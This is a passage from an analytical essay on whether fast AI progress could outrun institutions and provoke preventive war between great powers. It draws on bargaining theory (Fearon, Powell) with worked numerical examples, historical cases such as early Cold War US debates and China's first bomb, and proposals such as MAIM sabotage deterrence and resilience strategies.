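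Both sides later agreed in a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that AI systems might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, so record scores since the statement do not favour either view. They also agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people do, at least as well as the best of them and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. They expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least another fifty years. The three *AI 2027* signatories gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI.

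Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and an earlier sign of that would come from inside the AI companies. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. This is some evidence for AI Futures' view, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised it. The Census figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, as do ordinary economic growth and American unemployment below 5% in the spring of 2026.

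### Slow offices and fast attackers

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes a test of whether AI continues the pattern of earlier technologies. It does if labour markets, education and law adapt within years. If change overwhelms them within months, a sharper break is more likely. However, the test could give different results for different parts of society.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) apply their argument about slow adoption to the labour market but not to misuse. Someone who wants to cause harm does not have to redesign an organisation or satisfy a regulator first. The danger of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can withstand attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments could keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for long,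 because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium and rivals can match the best models within months.

In cyber security, slow adoption can widen the gap between attackers and defenders. A criminal can try a new model against a hospital's computers the day the model is released, while the hospital may need months to test and install better defences on equipment it cannot switch off. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend spreading defences across society, but they blame "sclerosis" in the federal government for the failure to invest in them.

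AI research is another domain that can change quickly while most of the economy changes slowly. The first premise is more plausible for such domains than for whole societies. In the earlier notation, *c* may be well below *a* for most employment law and far above it for rules on cyber weapons. Whether this amounts to turbulence depends on how much else relies on the domain where adaptation has fallen behind.

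Slow adoption does not guarantee calm. Henry Farrell argues in *Understanding AI as a social technology* (Programmable Mutter) that earlier technologies took so long to implement partly because they required deep social change, and people fought over which changes should happen and who should benefit. On this view, some of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is spent in political conflict. A country might adopt AI gradually and still be unable to agree on new rules for it.

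### How quickly governments respond

The timetable of the European Union's AI Act, one of the most ambitious attempts to regulate AI, gives some idea of how quickly institutions adapt. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for "high-risk" systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

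Companies and regulators were not ready, partly because the technical standards that would spell out the duties were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and moved the two deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The rules for the first group will now apply more than six and a half years after the original proposal. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow sixteenfold during that group's sixteen-month delay.

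But the postponement was a fairly quick adjustment. The EU took about eight months to amend a law that companies could not yet follow properly, and the same amendment added a ban, effective December 2026, on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The episode is clearer evidence of slow implementation than of turbulence. Courts still worked, and firms knew before the deadline which dates would apply. A late rule on recruitment software adds to the backlog of obsolete arrangements, but it does not make public order unreliable.

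Governments can also move too fast. Lawfare reports that some officials in Washington responded to the security risks of Claude Mythos by suggesting a licensing scheme, under which developers would have to prove a model safe before release, much as drug makers do with new medicines. The government soon shut down public access to Mythos entirely, over a vulnerability that Anthropic claimed was common in openly available models. If Anthropic was right, closing one model would have done little about the weakness. Bostrom and colleagues had warned of this sort of loss from bad regulation rushed through under pressure. Counting new rules would therefore overstate how fast a government is adapting.

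### Huntington on change and disorder

The idea that disorder follows when a society changes faster than its political institutions long predates the debate about AI. The American political scientist Samuel Huntington made it central to *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), which tried to explain the coups, riots and insurgencies in Asia, Africa and Latin America after the Second World War. Huntington argued that modernisation destabilises societies, even though modern societies tend to be stable. Many of his contemporaries expected economic development to bring stability.

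Huntington summarised the mechanism in three ratios:

- social mobilisation ÷ economic development = social frustration
- social frustration ÷ mobility opportunities = political participation
- political participation ÷ political institutionalisation = political instability

Social mobilisation is the process by which schooling, city life and mass media loosen old loyalties and raise people's hopes. If the economy cannot satisfy those hopes, people become frustrated, and if they cannot improve their position by moving or changing occupation, they turn to politics. Strong parties, legislatures and civil services can absorb their demands, but where these institutions are weak, the demands lead to strikes, riots and coups. This argument can be written as a series of ratios, though nobody could use them to calculate a country's instability.

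Huntington's theory supports the general form of the claim about AI, because in both cases the danger depends on how fast one thing changes relative to another. The details apply less well to AI. Huntington wrote mainly about states that were still building their institutions, and thought that organisations which had already survived varied challenges were more likely to adapt to new ones. By that standard, long-established democracies should cope better than those states did. AI also may not bring new groups into politics the way literacy and migration to cities did.

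The main criticism comes from the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who denied in *Does Modernization Breed Revolution?* (1973) that rapid change leads to revolt simply by building up strain and discontent. People can be miserable for a long time without being able to act together, and change that scatters a community may make revolt harder by destroying its organisation. Tilly's research on France did not find that collective violence rose and fell with the pace of urban growth. Tilly argued that revolution requires rivals who claim control of the state, a substantial part of the population that supports them, and a government unable or unwilling to suppress them.

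Huntington's argument can also become circular. If an observer judges institutions weak because a country is unstable, their weakness cannot explain the instability. A study of AI would need to measure adaptation separately from instability, for instance by how long governments take to revise a treaty or fill a gap in the law. If Tilly is right, even a large and well-measured backlog would not predict conflict without evidence about who could exploit it and what they would gain.

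## Why sudden shifts of power can lead to war

Tilly's point about revolts also applies to wars between states. An outdated arms treaty will not start a war unless some government expects to gain by fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) provides the standard account of when a rational government would expect this. It begins with the puzzle of why wars keep happening when both sides could avoid the death and destruction by agreeing beforehand to whatever division of territory or influence a war would produce.

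Fearon illustrates this with two players who may keep $100 if they can agree how to split it. Instead of agreeing, they can each pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each at least $31. A government's belief that a war was worth fighting therefore explains little about why the war happened. An explanation has to show why the two sides missed a bargain that both would have preferred.

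One possible reason is private information. Leaders know more about their own forces and resolve than their opponents do, and they have reason to exaggerate both. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, the Tsar's government refused to compromise because it thought Japan would not dare attack. Japan had better intelligence and a more accurate view of its own chances, but it could not convince Russia. Russia would not have believed a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

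Another reason might be that some things, such as a throne, cannot be divided. Fearon gives this less weight, because states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that two states could settle even a dispute like this by drawing lots, with the same odds as in a war and none of the destruction. The difficulty is that the loser could refuse to accept the result.

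Sudden shifts of power can lead to war through the commitment problem. Both sides would benefit from a peaceful bargain, but the side growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep it, and no court can enforce a bargain between states. The other side may then launch a preventive attack, which means attacking now because it expects to be weaker later.

A declining state can have a motive to attack now even if it never expects an invasion. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. It need not think its rival especially greedy or dishonest. In 1914 Russia might sincerely have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid a war, but everyone could see that a stronger Russia would be able to press Austria harder there, and that Austria would have to give way.

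Powell thinks private information is a poor explanation for some wars. In the usual models, the two sides would settle if they knew everything about each other. But in the late 1930s, Britain became less willing to accommodate Hitler as it grew more certain of his aims.

### A worked example

To illustrate Fearon's model of preventive war, suppose two states dispute a prize that yields 1 unit a year forever. Each values next year's yield at 0.9 of this year's, so the whole prize is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. The declining state would win a war with probability *p* if it fought now and *p′* if it fought next year. It loses 1 unit by fighting, whoever wins, and the war settles ownership permanently.

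Attacking now is therefore worth 10*p* − 1. If the declining state waits, the rising state can give it at most this year's whole yield, which is 1. Next year the rising state will offer only enough to prevent a war, which is 10*p′* − 1. Seen from today, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (10*p′* − 1), or 0.1 + 9*p′*. Attack pays when

10*p* − 9*p′* > 1.1.

If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.3 in one year, the left side is 5 − 2.7 = 2.3, so it attacks. If the same fall is spread over four years, at 0.05 a year, the left side is never more than 0.95, so it doesn't attack. The table shows what the rising state has to concede each year in the slower case.

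| Year | Chance of winning | Value of attacking now | Value today of next year's position | Concession needed this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 3.15 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 3.5 | 2.70 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 3.0 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 2.5 | 1.80 | 0.70 |
| 5 and after | 0.30 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 0.20 |

The rising state can make each of these payments out of that year's yield. In the sudden case it would have to concede 2.2 in the first year, when it has only 1 to give. It would gladly promise the rest later, but the declining state could not rely on that promise. If war would cost the rising state 1 as well, each side could expect 4 from fighting. Both would do better with a permanent payment of 0.45 a year, which would give the declining state 4.5 and the rising state 5.5. But a year later the rising state could cut the payment to 0.20 without provoking a war, and both governments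 know this in advance.

Whether war breaks out in this case depends on the speed of the shift, not its total size. This is one way a turbulent transition could be more dangerous than a smooth one that moved the same amount of power between the same states. Slowing the shift would remove the reason to attack, as would making the rising state's promise enforceable.

The stronger the declining state is to begin with, the smaller the yearly loss of power that will lead it to attack. If it has a 0.5 chance of winning a war, it attacks when that chance will drop by more than about 6.7 percentage points in a year. If it has a 0.9 chance, a drop of about 2.2 points is enough. A dominant state already needs most of the yield to stay content, so little is left to compensate it for getting weaker.

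The example also assumes that the rising state has all the bargaining power, which makes war more likely. Suppose instead that the declining state could set the terms next year, when its chance of winning has fallen to 0.3. The rising state would accept anything worth at least the 6 it could expect from a war, so the declining state could demand 4. Waiting would then be worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, more than the 4 it could get by attacking. If its chance fell to 0.2 instead, it could demand only 3, waiting would be worth 3.7, and it would attack even with all the bargaining power.

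Powell's general condition covers this harsher case. The bargaining surplus is the value of the whole prize minus what the two sides could secure by fighting today, which is 10 − 4 − 4 = 2 in the example. When the declining state's chance of winning falls to 0.2, the rising state could secure 7 by fighting next year, up from 4 this year. Discounted to today, 7 is worth 6.3, a gain of 2.3. War is unavoidable when this gain exceeds the surplus, as it does here.

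### What higher costs change

Making war more destructive does less to prevent it than one might expect, because it also weakens the declining state's threat to fight next year, on which its bargaining position will depend. If the losses from war rise from 1 to 3, attacking now at even odds is worth 5 − 3 = 2. Next year, with a 0.3 chance of winning, the state's expected gain of 3 would only equal its losses, so the threat to fight would be worth nothing. The state still attacks, because waiting would bring only this year's yield of 1.

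However, if war costs 4 or more, no fall in power, however steep, justifies an attack by a declining state that starts with a 0.5 chance of winning. At a cost of 4, attacking is worth 1, which the rising state can match by handing over this year's yield.

The highest cost of war that a declining state will accept depends on how bad the alternative is. So far, a state that loses the prize gets nothing. If it is instead subjugated, whether it loses a war or simply becomes too weak to resist, it might value that outcome at −1 a year, or −10 in all. A war at even odds is then worth 0 minus its cost. Waiting through a complete collapse of its power is worth 1 for the first year and −9 for the years after, or −8 in all. The ceiling on the cost it will accept therefore rises from 4 to 8. A government that expects submission to be terrible may accept a war that would be irrational if only a province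 were at stake, which matters for how far nuclear weapons deter preventive attacks.

### First strikes, strategic territory and the cost of deterrence

Powell finds the same mechanism when neither side is growing stronger. In the game over $100, suppose that whoever strikes first wins three times out of four. Striking first is then worth $75 − $20 = $55, and no split can give both players that much. A player who keeps talking gives the other the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift of power. An attack made for this reason is called pre-emptive, and the attacker is acting on an advantage it could lose within hours. Fearon doubts that this logic alone has often caused wars. The governments of 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had been at peace for years with the same weapons.

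The thing in dispute may itself be a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more. In a model by Fearon that Powell discusses, the stronger side can take territory piece by piece without a war if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. Fighting breaks out when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, shifts the balance sharply. In Powell's version, if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, fighting is certain only when a concession changes the probability of victory by at least 25 percentage points.

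Powell also describes a danger that can arise even when power is stable. Deterring an enemy costs money every year, and a war might end that expense. In the terms of the example, deterrence at 0.2 a year costs 2 in all, so a war that cost 1 and was sure to remove the threat would be cheaper.

### Objections to the theory

Some economists and political scientists have questioned how much this risk depends on the speed of the shift. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, modelled shifts that continue over any number of periods and found that relatively slow ones can also cause war if they persist. The war may come only after a delay, so a few calm years do not show that a power shift is safe. In the worked example, if the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.50 to 0.45 this year and then to 0.25 next year, it accepts a bargain this year and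 attacks next year.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raise a different problem: the theory explains how wars begin much better than how they end. If a state fights because it cannot trust its rival's promises, fighting removes that reason only if it destroys the rival or changes the situation so that the promises become credible. Yet many wars end in a settlement between two surviving states.

*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Two crises could look alike in every way an observer can measure, yet only one might end in war. Explaining a particular war would then be like explaining why a coin came up heads. The theory could still be right about what makes war more likely, but it would be a poor guide to whether a given shift in power will lead to war, and testing it would require many cases.

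### The historical record

The best-known collection of cases is in *Destined for War* (2017), by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. The book lists sixteen occasions in the past five centuries when a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, twelve of which ended in war. The four peaceful cases are the rise of Spain against Portugal, the United States against Britain, the Soviet Union against the United States, and Germany within Europe after the Cold War. Allison calls the danger "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian who traced the Peloponnesian War to Athens's growing power and the fear this caused in Sparta.

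Critics such as the political scientist Steve Chan object to how Allison chose and classified these cases. The list may leave out shifts of power that both sides managed quietly, because they are harder to remember than rivalries that led to great wars. Such omissions would inflate the 75% rate. If historians had overlooked 24 peaceful transitions, for example, the true rate would be 12 in 40, or 30%. Nobody knows how many are missing, since the number depends on what counts as a rising power and a ruling one.

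Some of the twelve wars also fit Fearon's theory, although Allison's labels of "rising" and "ruling" power obscure this. The theory depends on how each government expects its position to change over the next few years. Allison treats the First World War as a contest between a rising Germany and a ruling Britain, but Fearon points to Germany's fear of a rising Russia, which made German leaders willing to run a serious risk of war. He still thinks it hard to argue that this fear caused the war by itself, because those leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. In 1941 Japan was the rising power on Allison's list and also the one that attacked. It had gained on the United States for decades, but that year an oil embargo and a huge American naval programme meant that its chances in a war would soon get much worse.

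Scholars disagree widely about how often preventive motives cause wars. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. The political scientist Jack Levy argues that preventive motives are rarely enough on their own. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow examined wars since 1648 and concluded that rising and dominant powers fought far more often over standing than over security or material interest. He found no support in these data for power transition theories or rationalist theories of war.

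Lebow's result is a serious challenge, but it depends on his reading of motives. A government may fight to preserve its standing because it expects to lose it soon, and an analyst could classify that war under either motive. Pre-emptive wars are easier to identify and seem very rare. Dan Reiter's article *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) found only three among 67 wars between states since 1816.

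The theory of preventive war is also hard to test statistically. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* notes that the theory concerns leaders' expectations about future power, while most data record only the power that states actually had. A state that attacks and wins may never undergo the decline it feared, so the data would show a war but no shift in power. Shifts that governments expected and successfully bargained over would appear as shifts without war. Both cases make the theory look weaker than it is.

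Shifts of power between states are common, but the evidence suggests that they rarely lead to preventive war. This is consistent with the worked example, because the relative strength of large states seldom changes by several percentage points in a year. The more useful historical question is what governments did when they expected an unusually fast change.

### The American debate over preventive war

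The United States faced such a change after 1945. It alone had atomic weapons, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build them. Within months of Hiroshima, General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, wrote that a truly realistic country would destroy any potential enemy's capacity to make atomic weapons before that enemy became a threat.

The United States first tried a bargain, proposing the Baruch Plan to the United Nations in June 1946. The plan would have placed dangerous atomic work everywhere under an international authority, and the United States would have given up its bombs once inspection and control were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and the two governments never agreed. Each was asking the other to give up its advantage in exchange for a promise about the future, which is an almost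 pure example of the commitment problem.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Only weeks earlier, the Central Intelligence Agency had judged mid-1953 the most likely date. The shift came faster than the US government had planned for, and more officials began to argue publicly for war. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews called on Americans to become "aggressors for peace". A few days later, Major General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week if ordered to. The State Department disowned Matthews's speech, the Air Force suspended Anderson, and President Harry Truman told the nation that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

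Moral objections to an attack were sincere and probably important, but the military case for one was also weaker than it looked. The United States had only nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, thirteen in 1947 and about fifty in 1948. In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic offensive against seventy Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40% but would not by itself force a surrender. Soviet armies could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. In the model's terms, war would have been very costly, and the chance of a decisive victory was not high even during the American nuclear monopoly.

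The decline was also less sudden than a single test suggested. NSC-68, a secret policy review of April 1950, estimated that the Soviet Union would have about 200 bombs by mid-1954 and could then do grave damage with a surprise attack. The review considered preventive war but rejected it, partly on moral grounds and partly because a first strike would probably not be decisive. It instead recommended a rapid build-up of American and allied strength. After the Korean War began, Truman adopted this course and American military spending roughly tripled. The simple model leaves out the possibility that a declining state can sometimes slow its decline, which may leave it better off than fighting would.

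The idea of preventive war outlasted Truman's presidency. In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Dwight Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at "the most propitious moment". By 1954 he had publicly dismissed preventive war, and a formal policy paper rejected it that December.

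One case cannot establish why leaders refrained, since moral, military and political reasons all favored restraint. But it shows that officials in a democracy took the argument for preventive war seriously. The outcome is only partly reassuring, because a state with a larger arsenal and a weaker opponent might have decided differently.

### Commitments that have kept power shifts peaceful

A rising state can reassure others by giving up some of its new strength, which it then cannot use against them. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to allow its rivals comparable gains, which reduced their reason to attack it. Such reassurance works only if the parties can reliably transfer or limit the sources of power.

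A state's economic growth alarms its rivals less when it does not turn into weapons. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* gives the example of West Germany and Japan in the 1980s, which grew rich without arming to match and were not regarded as military threats. The article discusses work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that the shifts large and rapid enough to create a serious danger usually come from decisions to arm. If rivals can see a state carrying out such a decision, the threat of a preventive attack may deter it, making the attack unnecessary. The danger is greatest when a state could arm in secret, because its rivals may then attack on suspicion, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

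Germany's commitments were unusually thorough. West Germany renounced the manufacture of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in 1954, placed its forces under allied command, and shared control of its coal and steel industries with its neighbours. When the country reunified in 1990, it confirmed the renunciation and accepted a ceiling of 370,000 troops. With foreign forces on its soil and membership in a common market, Germany had much to lose by breaking these promises, and its neighbours could see whether it was keeping them.

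A treaty without such support can still delay a sudden shift of power. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States accepted equality with Britain in battleships, though it could have outbuilt every rival, and Japan accepted three battleships for every five allowed to each of them. Battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, so each navy could check on the others. The limits lasted until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would leave. Until then they prevented a sudden shift in the ships they covered, but the treaty could not stop a government from leaving.

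## Whether advanced AI would provoke a war between great powers

Governments would find AI much harder to count than battleships. A company can copy a finished model within hours, and a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show whether the machines inside are training a chatbot or planning attacks on missile silos. If AI systems could do the work of weapons designers, codebreakers and staff officers, the balance of power might change greatly before anyone outside the leading country knew.

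In Fearon's terms, the declining state would be whichever great power had the weaker AI, even if its economy and armed forces were still growing. People disagree mainly about whether that state's motive to attack early could ever outweigh its fear of nuclear war.

### Instability and failure to navigate

In 2024 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt divided the danger of nuclear war during rapid AI progress into two parts. The first, "fundamental instability", is the risk that there is no peaceful arrangement that every state able to start a war would prefer to fighting. The second, "failure to navigate", is the risk that such an arrangement exists but leaders miss it.

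Fundamental instability could come from the commitment problem. States keep many promises today because they expect to deal with each other again and could suffer for cheating. A state that pulled far enough ahead in AI might be able to cheat without consequences. A government with a secret weapon would also be unable to prove its strength without helping its enemies prepare, a difficulty Japan faced before its war with Russia in 1904.

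Leaders could mishandle the transition for more ordinary reasons. They would have to judge weapons that nobody had used and that might be superseded within a year, and they would have no similar episode to learn from. National pride might also rule out settlements that would otherwise suit everyone, such as giving an international body some control over AI.

Only part of this danger supports the claim about turbulence. If institutions kept up with AI, leaders would have current treaties, tested lines of communication and officials who understood the technology, so they would miss fewer peaceful settlements. Better institutions might also remove some fundamental instability by making promises enforceable. But if no treaty could make them enforceable, the speed of the technology would create a motive for war even in a well-governed world.

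Cotton-Barratt also offers a rough argument for someone who doesn't know whether AI will raise or lower the risk of nuclear war. If AI is as likely to multiply the yearly risk by ten as to divide it by ten, the average is 5.05 times the present risk. The result depends heavily on the factors chosen. If the risk is as likely to double as to fall to zero, the average equals the present risk.

He thinks failure to navigate is the easier part to reduce. Governments could obtain good analysis early and work out in advance how to share the wealth and power that AI brings. He stresses sharing power as well because many people would reject a generous income without any say in what happens to them.

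### What leaders would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash examine the trailing state's choice in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published by RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. They ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human abilities, could tempt states into war. In their framework, leaders weigh how far AGI will shift the balance of power, whether an attack would prevent the shift, how much the attack would harm their own state (above all through escalation), and whether conflict with the rival is coming anyway. The danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to quickly bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the winner's lead to last.

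Whether advanced AI provokes a preventive war depends more on leaders' beliefs about the technology than on the technology itself, because a preventive attack has to come before anyone knows what the technology can do. A government might start a war over a system that would have fallen short of expectations, or ignore one that was about to make its army obsolete.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on belief. Let *a* be the probability a leader assigns to the rival gaining a decisive advantage from AI, *h* the probability that the rival would then use it to subjugate others, and *s* the probability that an attack would prevent this. Let *D* be the loss from subjugation and *C* the expected cost of attacking. Attack pays if

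*a* × *h* × *s* × *D* > *C*.

Suppose that *D* is 100 and that an attack carries a 5% chance of nuclear war, which would be a loss of 100, plus other costs of 1. Then *C* is 6. A sceptical leader with *a* = 0.1, *h* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.4 expects a benefit of 2 and does not attack. A leader who has come to believe in transformative AI, with *a* = 0.8, expects a benefit of 16 and attacks, even though the machines are the same in both cases. These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out the option of waiting. A leader who can attack just as well next year has good reason to wait for more information, so the belief that the chance is about to disappear is especially dangerous.

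The same formula shows why attacks might remain rare. If the rival could rebuild within months, *s* might be only 0.1, and even the convinced leader would expect a benefit of 4. If the chance of nuclear war were 20%, *C* would be 21 and the attack would again be a mistake. Burdette and Demelash, who are among the more sceptical writers on this subject, think a preventive attack is unlikely.

American policy towards China's first atomic bomb is a real case in which beliefs differed this much. President John Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China might be intolerable, and his officials looked into destroying its weapons facilities, possibly with Soviet help. A State Department study then concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance of power very little. By September 1964 the bomb was closer to completion, but officials were less frightened of it, and President Lyndon Johnson's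 advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested the bomb the next month.

Import AI, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, concludes from the RAND study that teaching policymakers AI will transform the world may help them prepare, but may also persuade some of them that they must not let a rival develop it first. Staying silent is hardly an option now that the American government officially calls the technology "super intelligence", but people who brief governments can still choose how much certainty they convey. Telling an official that the first country to build AGI will dominate the world forever gives them a forecast that nobody can support and makes *a* as large as possible.

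### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang describe how the threat of attack could be a source of stability. Under what they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, no state would make an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name copies mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack the other without being destroyed in return.

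Sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If this failed, the attacker could openly disable a data centre by cutting off its power or cooling, or bomb it as a last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe the great powers are already more or less in this position, because data centres are large and vulnerable. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities, and allowing enough inspection to show which projects are harmless. Besides deterrence, they recommend keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening their own country's economy and armed forces.

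The idea is appealing because it gives a frightened state an option short of war. In the formula, covert sabotage has a much lower *C* than an invasion or a nuclear strike. The threat of sabotage could also slow the power shift, if the leading state gave up its fastest projects to avoid provoking an attack.

But a bid for dominance is hard to recognise, unlike a missile launch, because the training run that produces a better office assistant may also produce a better designer of weapons. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses MAIM partly by this comparison with nuclear deterrence. A defender of MAIM can answer that nuclear deterrence also held despite vague thresholds, since NATO never told Moscow exactly which advance in Germany would bring a nuclear reply. Yet both sides could see whether tanks had crossed the border, whereas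 a government enforcing MAIM would have to infer its rival's intentions from electricity use and stolen documents.

Sabotage may also fail to stop a determined state for long. The Stuxnet computer worm, which security experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran kept accumulating enriched uranium. A state that expected sabotage would keep copies of its models in several places and hide its most important work. Its rivals would then know less about the project and have more reason to strike early. MAIM could therefore produce the suspicion and hurry it is supposed to prevent, particularly in its first years, before the great powers had learned each other's limits.

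### Resilience and restraint

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to be able to survive whatever happens on the way to AGI. Under their strategy, the government would make the AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared, rather than try to win the race to AGI or limit its pace. This would discourage attacks and keep the government's options open in a future it cannot predict.

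Frelinger and Mueller draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In the 1950s a surprise attack on a few airfields might have destroyed most of a country's bombers. Once both sides had missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, striking first offered little reward. Similarly, if damage to one data centre would delay American AI by only a few days, an enemy would gain almost nothing by attacking it. This lowers *s* in the formula. Good countermeasures would also lower *a*, because a rival's breakthrough would no longer threaten to be decisive.

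These two effects protect different countries. If the United States is ahead, China is the country most tempted to launch a preventive attack. Hardening American data centres makes that attack less useful, but it doesn't make China feel safer, and China might even read it as preparation for a bid for dominance. China would feel safer if it were confident it could counter American weapons, but the United States is unlikely to help with that. Countermeasures are also hard to plan because nobody knows what the weapons will be, and a countermeasure that takes five years to build is of little use if the threat changes every year.

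*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to MAIM's threats of preventive war. Restraint would mean that states give up some of the uses of AI that most alarm their rivals, such as hunting for the rivals' missile submarines. Assurance would mean giving rivals evidence that they had done so. If this worked, it would address the commitment problem more directly than sabotage or resilience would, because the leading state would have less power to abuse and its rivals could see that.

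The evidence would be hard to provide. Inspectors could count advanced chips, which only a few factories in the world can make, and measure the electricity a data centre consumes, but improvements in software would be harder to detect. If AI systems become ten times cheaper to run each year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse reported, a fixed number of chips could run ten times as many equally capable systems a year after an agreement came into force. A limit on chips would have to tighten continually to hold the number of systems constant, and each revision would need the consent of the state it hurt most.

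A government could combine parts of all three strategies, but only with care. Resilience and restraint are compatible, because a country that can survive a rival's cheating can accept an imperfect agreement. Threats of sabotage are hard to combine with assurance, because inspectors who record where the chips are also produce a list of targets.

### Game models of the race

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a sequence of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments would gain from mutual cooperation, which brings the most economic growth, but each does better by being hostile whatever the other does, so they end up sabotaging each other.

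The following payoffs are invented to show the structure. The first number in each pair is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

| | B cooperates | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A sabotages | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If B sabotages, A gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by cooperating. A therefore sabotages in either case. B reasons the same way, so both sabotage and each gets 2. Each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

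Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each makes the competition fiercer and less stable. This is surprising for repeated play, since players who meet again can normally punish cheating and so learn to cooperate. Repetition may not help here because a player who wins an early round with a new weapon need not fear punishment in later ones. Cotton-Barratt raises the same worry about promises.

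Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse, the spread of AI to more actors, and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. In the invented game, suppose that each country that chooses sabotage also lowers both countries' payoffs by 1.5, because governments in a hostile race hide their work and skip safety tests. A now gets 2.5 by sabotaging a cooperative B, less than the 3 it gets by cooperating. If B sabotages, A gets −0.5 by cooperating and −1 by retaliating. Cooperation is now better for A whatever B does. Sabotage gains a country 1 in the original table, so any shared reduction above 1 reverses the result.

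A related model from RAND reduces the problem to whether a state should speed up its work on AGI, given the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks of going fast. In both models, a leader who expects AI to be powerful has a strong reason to race if they think it will be easy to control, and a reason to cooperate if they think it will be hard to control. Neither model can show which belief governments hold, and both treat a country as a single player, although real governments have to deal with companies, armed services and parties that disagree about the payoffs.

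### Why nuclear deterrence might hold

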